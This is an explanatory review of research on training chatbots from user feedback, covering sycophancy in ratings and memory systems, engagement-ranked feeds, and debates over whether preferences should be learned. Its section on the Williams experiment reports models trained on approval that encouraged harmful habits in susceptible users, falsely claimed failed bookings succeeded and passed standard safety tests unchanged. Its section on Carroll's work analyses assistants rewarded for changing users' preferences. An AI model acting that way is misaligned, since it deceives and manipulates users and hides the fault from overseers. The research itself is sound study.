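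Some transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted, which they later regretted. Some said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

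Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe. They also did so when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when people had acted, or judged something, against their own values, and in many of these conversations they expressed regret. People who don't notice that they have been misled have no reason to complain, so collecting more ratings of this kind would not correct the error.

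The comparison doesn't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings. People who seek validation may rate everything generously, and the data don't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during 2025, but this could reflect a change in who leaves ratings or in how much people confide. Anthropic built both the chatbot and the models that classified the conversations, although the classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on its usage data, which allows some independent checking.

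Companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, generated 32 replies to each and had the reward model choose among them. Letting it choose from more replies didn't substantially change the share of risky ones it picked. It therefore didn't show the apparent bias in users' ratings, but it provided little protection against risky replies.

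Human judgments collected for training also favour agreement less than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared the replies people chose with those they rejected in Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, the last of which contains choices by paid crowdworkers.

| | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable |
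|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In some of these cases the user was right, so preferring the more agreeable reply was harmless. But when users made false claims about morality or other people, that reply still led by 23 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, though it trailed by 2 points on Community Alignment. The result evidently depends on who gives the judgments and what they think they are judging. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy would result. A modest preference could still have a large effect under heavy optimisation, as with the business plan.

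Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded chatbots for not correcting users who were wrong. After training on rules that promoted 20 such values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that promoted the opposite values. The team had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

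### Memory and agreement

A chatbot can also become more agreeable after training because of the information it stores about its user. In May 2025, OpenAI said that this memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Experiments since then have given models the same question with and without personal context, so that any systematic difference between the answers comes from that context.

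For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students take their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. Each student asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. For some answers, the models had a student's full conversations as context. For others, they had a *memory profile*, a short summary of what those conversations revealed about the student.

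| | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

The changes are estimates from a regression. Memory profiles had a large effect on three of the models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Conversations unrelated to the student also made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points.

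The students also rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made the explanations match better only when it could correctly infer their politics, so in this case understanding the person more accurately led to more mirroring. Mirroring may be welcome in a film recommendation, but it is a poor way to explain a tax policy to someone who wants to understand it.

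Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have challenged or qualified the claim. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect was much smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

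Memory systems can also distort what happened. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users expressed a misconception to an assistant and later asked a question on the same subject. The researchers compared models given the whole conversation with models given only what a commercial memory system had stored. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any context.

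| Correct answers that switched to the user's error | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the way these systems shorten a conversation. The systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's view. If the user then admitted the mistake, however, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy.

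Stored memories also corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions when the user had been right. The models seem to give remembered statements a lot of weight whether or not they are true.

Two more benchmarks study the same problem. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made replies more deferential for users with varied backgrounds and interests.

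These results are compatible with the earlier success of written notes, which recorded how people wanted their answers. A preference for short answers is relevant to nearly every reply, but a patient's belief that antibiotics cure colds shouldn't change what the chatbot says about antibiotics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest filtering profiles, summarising them differently or leaving them out when a question calls for correction. The system would have to recognise such questions, and their experiment doesn't test whether it could.

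These experiments show that personal context can change a model's answers. They don't measure how often this happens in commercial products, where memories may be sparse or out of date, or whether people would act on the answers.

### What people engage with and what they want to see

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted *engagement*, such as likes, replies and time spent looking, long before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared such a ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order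 and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

People liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a feed in time order. A company that measured only time spent would conclude that people preferred the algorithm.

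Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards opponents. Asking people what they want therefore corrected a bias towards angry, partisan tweets but may have strengthened a bias towards the reader's own side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

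Because each person judged both feeds, the differences between them come from the ranking, not from whom the person followed. The study doesn't show whether the effects last, because people answered after each tweet. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. The algorithm may also have influenced whom people followed.

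*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why engagement can mislead a ranking system. The researchers asked 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, including tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person, then compared rankings of these values on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

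People's values matched posts from the accounts they followed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30, but correlated slightly negatively with the values that the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The values in posts that people liked or reposted agreed with their own. The values in posts they replied to had almost no correlation with their own (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user likes five posts about gardening and angrily replies to one about a politician she detests. At the maximum weight, her reply counts for more than five times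 as much as the five likes combined, so the system would show her more of the politician.

The system models people wrongly when it treats a reply as evidence that the user wants more of the same, because for some people a reply is hardly evidence of that. More data would only make the system more confident in its error. However, only 149 participants supplied the posts used to study their own engagement, and replies made up just 6.8% of that engagement. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

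### A controlled experiment with simulated users

To test whether training on approval causes harmful behaviour, researchers have to train a model that way and watch what changes. Doing this with vulnerable people would be unethical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to be safe, and placed it in four settings:

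- a user with a personal problem wants support for a harmful habit
- a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails where she can't see it
- a user is unsure whether to do something harmful
- a user asks about a divisive political issue

Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. At first, the model gave almost no harmful replies in most settings. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed similar problems.

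In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a personal problem. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-help test with only 2% of users susceptible. The model could infer which users were susceptible from background information, such as signs that someone was easily led. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others sound advice.

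A simple calculation shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 70%.

| Policy | Average approval with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 70.4% |

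Treating people differently gets the most approval, so training favours it. A developer would see average approval rise by one percentage point and might think it a small improvement. Personal reward models fitted to each user's ratings would favour the same policy.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead caused a subtler problem by discouraging people from travelling.

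Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often gave the trained models much the same scores as before training. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores didn't change. Such tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. In the personal-problem setting, a language model could detect the harmful replies when it checked conversations like those used in training, but usually only the developer has access to such conversations.

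This experiment is the clearest evidence that training on approval can by itself produce harmful behaviour and direct it at particular people, because the researchers controlled the feedback and could observe the model before and after training. But they wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so we can't infer from this experiment how many real people would do so, or whether a company's full training process, with its other reward signals, would give the same result.

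## Arguments over whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Thumbs-up ratings can misrepresent what a chatbot's users want, and better data may correct some of those errors. Some psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers raise the deeper objection that people often have no settled preference to learn, or that satisfying the preference they have may do them or others little good.

### Preferences that depend on the question

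Suppose one bet gives a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and another gives a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. On average they pay about $7.80 and $8.30. Given the choice, most people take the first bet, but most put a higher price on the second when asked to price both. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* uses this pair to illustrate an effect that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first demonstrated in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, which gives the size of the prize more influence than it has when they choose between bets. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, people can reverse their preference more than half the time when researchers design the bets for this purpose.

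An assistant would therefore learn opposite rewards from choices and from prices. Suppose a person chooses the likelier win over the long shot 80% of the time, but prices the long shot higher 80% of the time. A Boltzmann model fitted to equal numbers of each answer would represent her as indifferent, although she answers each kind of question consistently. Adjusting beta doesn't help, because with any positive beta the model predicts the same favourite in both tasks.

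Such findings led to the view, described by Slovic (1995) in *The construction of preference*, that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had. If so, whoever designs the question influences the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which changing only the question shifted people's preferences towards whichever formula the researchers had chosen. This can make the answers easier to learn from, but the answers then come partly from the designer.

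Chatbot ratings show similar instability. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report that one person in the PRISM data rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, a person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls but rated a reworded version harmless. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so averaging everyone's answers may not cancel the errors.

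The same data support a less drastic conclusion, that some preferences may be stable enough to learn. When two prompts in the second dataset meant the same thing, people's ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. Gârbacea argues that tastes in communication style are fairly stable, while tolerance for risk varies with the situation, as it should, so a model should treat the two differently.

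An assistant can test a preference by asking about it again later in different words and checking whether the answer predicts what the person does. Repeating the question in the same format reduces random error but not the format's effect on the answers. Simple tastes, such as wanting short replies, are more likely to pass this test than judgments about unfamiliar moral questions. Nobody has yet shown whether screening out unstable answers produces better reward models.

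### Getting what you want without being better off

A stable preference can still rest on a mistake. Suppose a traveller wants the 7 am train because she thinks her appointment is at nine, when it is at eleven. An assistant could predict her choice perfectly and still get her up two hours earlier than necessary.

One answer is to aim for *informed preferences*, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This is easy when the assistant knows which fact she has wrong, because it can correct her and see whether she changes her mind. Working out what she would want if she had no false beliefs at all is much harder. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss philosophers who define what is good by the judgments of an ideal observer, someone fully informed, impartial and calm, and on one version omniscient.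 No one can collect ratings from such an observer, so the assistant would have to guess its judgments without data to check them against.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A wheelchair user who has lived for years near a station without a lift may stop wanting to travel. An assistant that learns from her choices would conclude that she likes staying at home and stop suggesting trips, even after the station installs a lift. Giving her more information might not help, since she may have no false beliefs to correct.

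Overriding her preference risks paternalism. She may really like being at home, and an assistant that decides otherwise replaces her idea of a good life with its developer's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a choice is hard, an assistant should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. Here it could mention the lift, offer a trip and accept her answer. This leaves the decision with her, but one offer may not change a preference formed over many years, so the assistant still has to judge how often to ask again.

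### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll and colleagues set out formally what happens when preferences change. They add a set of *cognitive states*, written θ, to the Markov decision process. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as her values, beliefs and mood, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities become

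T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the chance that action a leads to both a new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. An assistance game keeps θ fixed, whereas here the assistant's actions can change it. The total reward of a policy then depends on which θ scores each step, and nothing in the mathematics says which one should.

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to the conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the theories. The table compares two policies over three days.

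| Whose judgment counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories daily | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Whoever Bob is at the end | 30 | 300 | Show them |
| Whoever Bob is at the start of each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Both Bobs, each with a veto | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leave him alone |

If we evaluate the assistant by Bob's judgment after it has influenced him, it can change him into someone who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

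Scoring each day by Bob's preferences on that day gives the assistant a reason to change him, even though it sounds fairer. Over two days, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0, but over three or more days converting him scores higher. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward after it is higher than the best possible average without it.

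Siding with the original Bob looks safe here only because he began with an outlook most of us would endorse. If he had already been a believer when the assistant learned his preferences, the assistant would work to keep him one. Siding with the earlier self can also make the later one miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that acted on this ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

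The veto allows a plan only if every possible self does at least as well as it would with no assistant. This prevents all of these harms, but it often rules out everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all, including planning just one step ahead and using the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant. Each either permitted bad influence in some example or was too cautious to be much use.

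They also tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it does, she is energised and wants the nudges to continue. Many people who side with the original Bob will side with the later Diana, so no rule based only on the numbers can satisfy them in both cases.

One reply is that the numbers leave out important facts: Bob's new beliefs are false, and Diana may have wished all along that she were more active. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express people's preferences about how they change. A fuller model could, but someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate.

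One could also object that adding up the scores of different selves assumes a point means the same to each. If the original Bob rated the theories at −1,000, converting him would no longer produce a net gain within three days, but the believer could raise his own score in response. Better measurement of each self's preferences wouldn't settle whose scale to use.

The examples are tiny and contain no data from real people, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

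AI systems would still influence people without building personal models of them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes over that time came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised, though people with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has changed what they want.

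### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim to follow norms suited to its role rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. Such norms might require a travel assistant to admit when it is unsure what the traveller wants, mention refund terms even if she never asks, and refuse to book with a stolen card. It would still learn whether she likes slow trains, but would use that knowledge within the norms.

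They say developers already do something like this. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, rather than what they would want as users, so their judgments are evidence about a standard for good answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this point and adds that a trained model keeps the standard from the time of data collection while its users and the world change.

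The case for agreement is partly practical, because people who would never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes may accept a short list of rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so a system that follows pooled preferences would write the stories. A norm could instead give copyright holders a veto.

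The main difficulty is that an assistant has to learn norms from people too, so most of the earlier problems return. The reactor ratings that changed with the wording were judgments about harm, which a norm would cover. Behaviour is just as ambiguous, since a driver who speeds may reject the speed limit or accept it and fail to keep to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. They treat preferences as data for learning norms and say an assistant must still learn what each user prefers.

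Norms still have some advantages as a target for learning. People can write them down and argue about them in public, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network. Because one set of norms covers many users, a developer can collect evidence for it more carefully than for each person's tastes.

Agreement may be hard to reach. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the PRISM data and describes preferences about guardrails and human-like chatbots as openly controversial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree to under suitable conditions, or letting each group run its own system when this does little harm to others. But a hypothetical agreement is as hard to observe as an ideal observer's preferences. Separate systems don't help when one group's system harms another group, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise as the more dangerous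 case.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI systems should always be accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to people only within those limits. It defends these limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. That is itself a claim about people's preferences, though researchers could test it more easily than a complete ranking of everything someone cares about.

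### Serving one person and protecting others

Even if norms set the limits, developers still have to decide how far to adapt a model to each user within those limits. Gârbacea argues for personal models on moral grounds, saying that training on pooled preferences imposes the majority's norms on everyone, while personalisation respects people's right to define their own values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the related criticism that pooling hides how it settles trade-offs between values.

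Gârbacea describes the risks of personalisation as manageable and the losses from refusing it as certain. The second claim is too strong for the average user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment with real people, personalisation was only marginally better than pooled tuning. The claim is more convincing for people with unusual tastes, whose preferences an average can hide.

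Critics worry that personal models will narrow what people see. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalising merely replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Pooled models can narrow opinion too. Gârbacea cites research in which the number of neutral essays on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models.

Narrowing can also happen without any model of the user. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events using a chatbot, ordinary filters or both. Those with only the chatbot searched an average of 1.10 event categories, compared with 1.87 for those with only filters and 1.62 for those with both. The chatbot returned the closest matches to each request, so people saw more of what they already had in mind.

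Gârbacea answers that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn this preference too. It could then satisfy a user's tastes while guaranteeing some variety of viewpoints, although someone has to choose which ones to include. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that personalised models are also more persuasive than generic ones. It suggests letting users control how far an assistant adapts to their views and offering them a version that doesn't adapt at all.

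Privacy is a harder problem because a personal model needs personal information. Even preferences about writing style can reveal someone's politics, health or finances. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little data as possible, using training methods that protect privacy, and letting people see, correct and delete what a system has learned. These aims can conflict, since a profile in plain words is the easiest kind both for its owner to correct and for a thief to use. An assistant that stores less will also ask more questions or make more mistakes.

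The user's preferences may also leave out other people's interests. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on 450 cases in elder care, paediatrics and veterinary medicine, in which a carer asks about a patient's treatment. The researchers varied what the carer wanted but kept the medical facts the same. When the carer preferred a clinically worse option, the models switched to inappropriate care substantially more often than in neutral conversations. It made little difference overall whether the patient or the carer expressed the preference, even though the carer would not bear the consequences.

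Gârbacea's framework would forbid this. It lets a system adapt its style and tone freely, requires safeguards when the system adapts on sensitive or value-laden topics, and requires it to treat accuracy, safety and harm to others the same way for everyone. A carer could therefore ask for simpler language but not for worse treatment. The test results suggest that models can't yet be trusted to make these distinctions on their own.

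A rule about individual answers will miss some harm to others because it builds up gradually. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent aligned only with its user ignores the harm it does to third parties. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how this can happen without bad intent when people share a space. A robot might keep one resident's path clear by moving boxes, a few at a time, into a corner that another resident needs to reach. To avoid this, the robot would need to estimate what the second resident wants or can still do, but she has given it no ratings or instructions and may not want it to study her.
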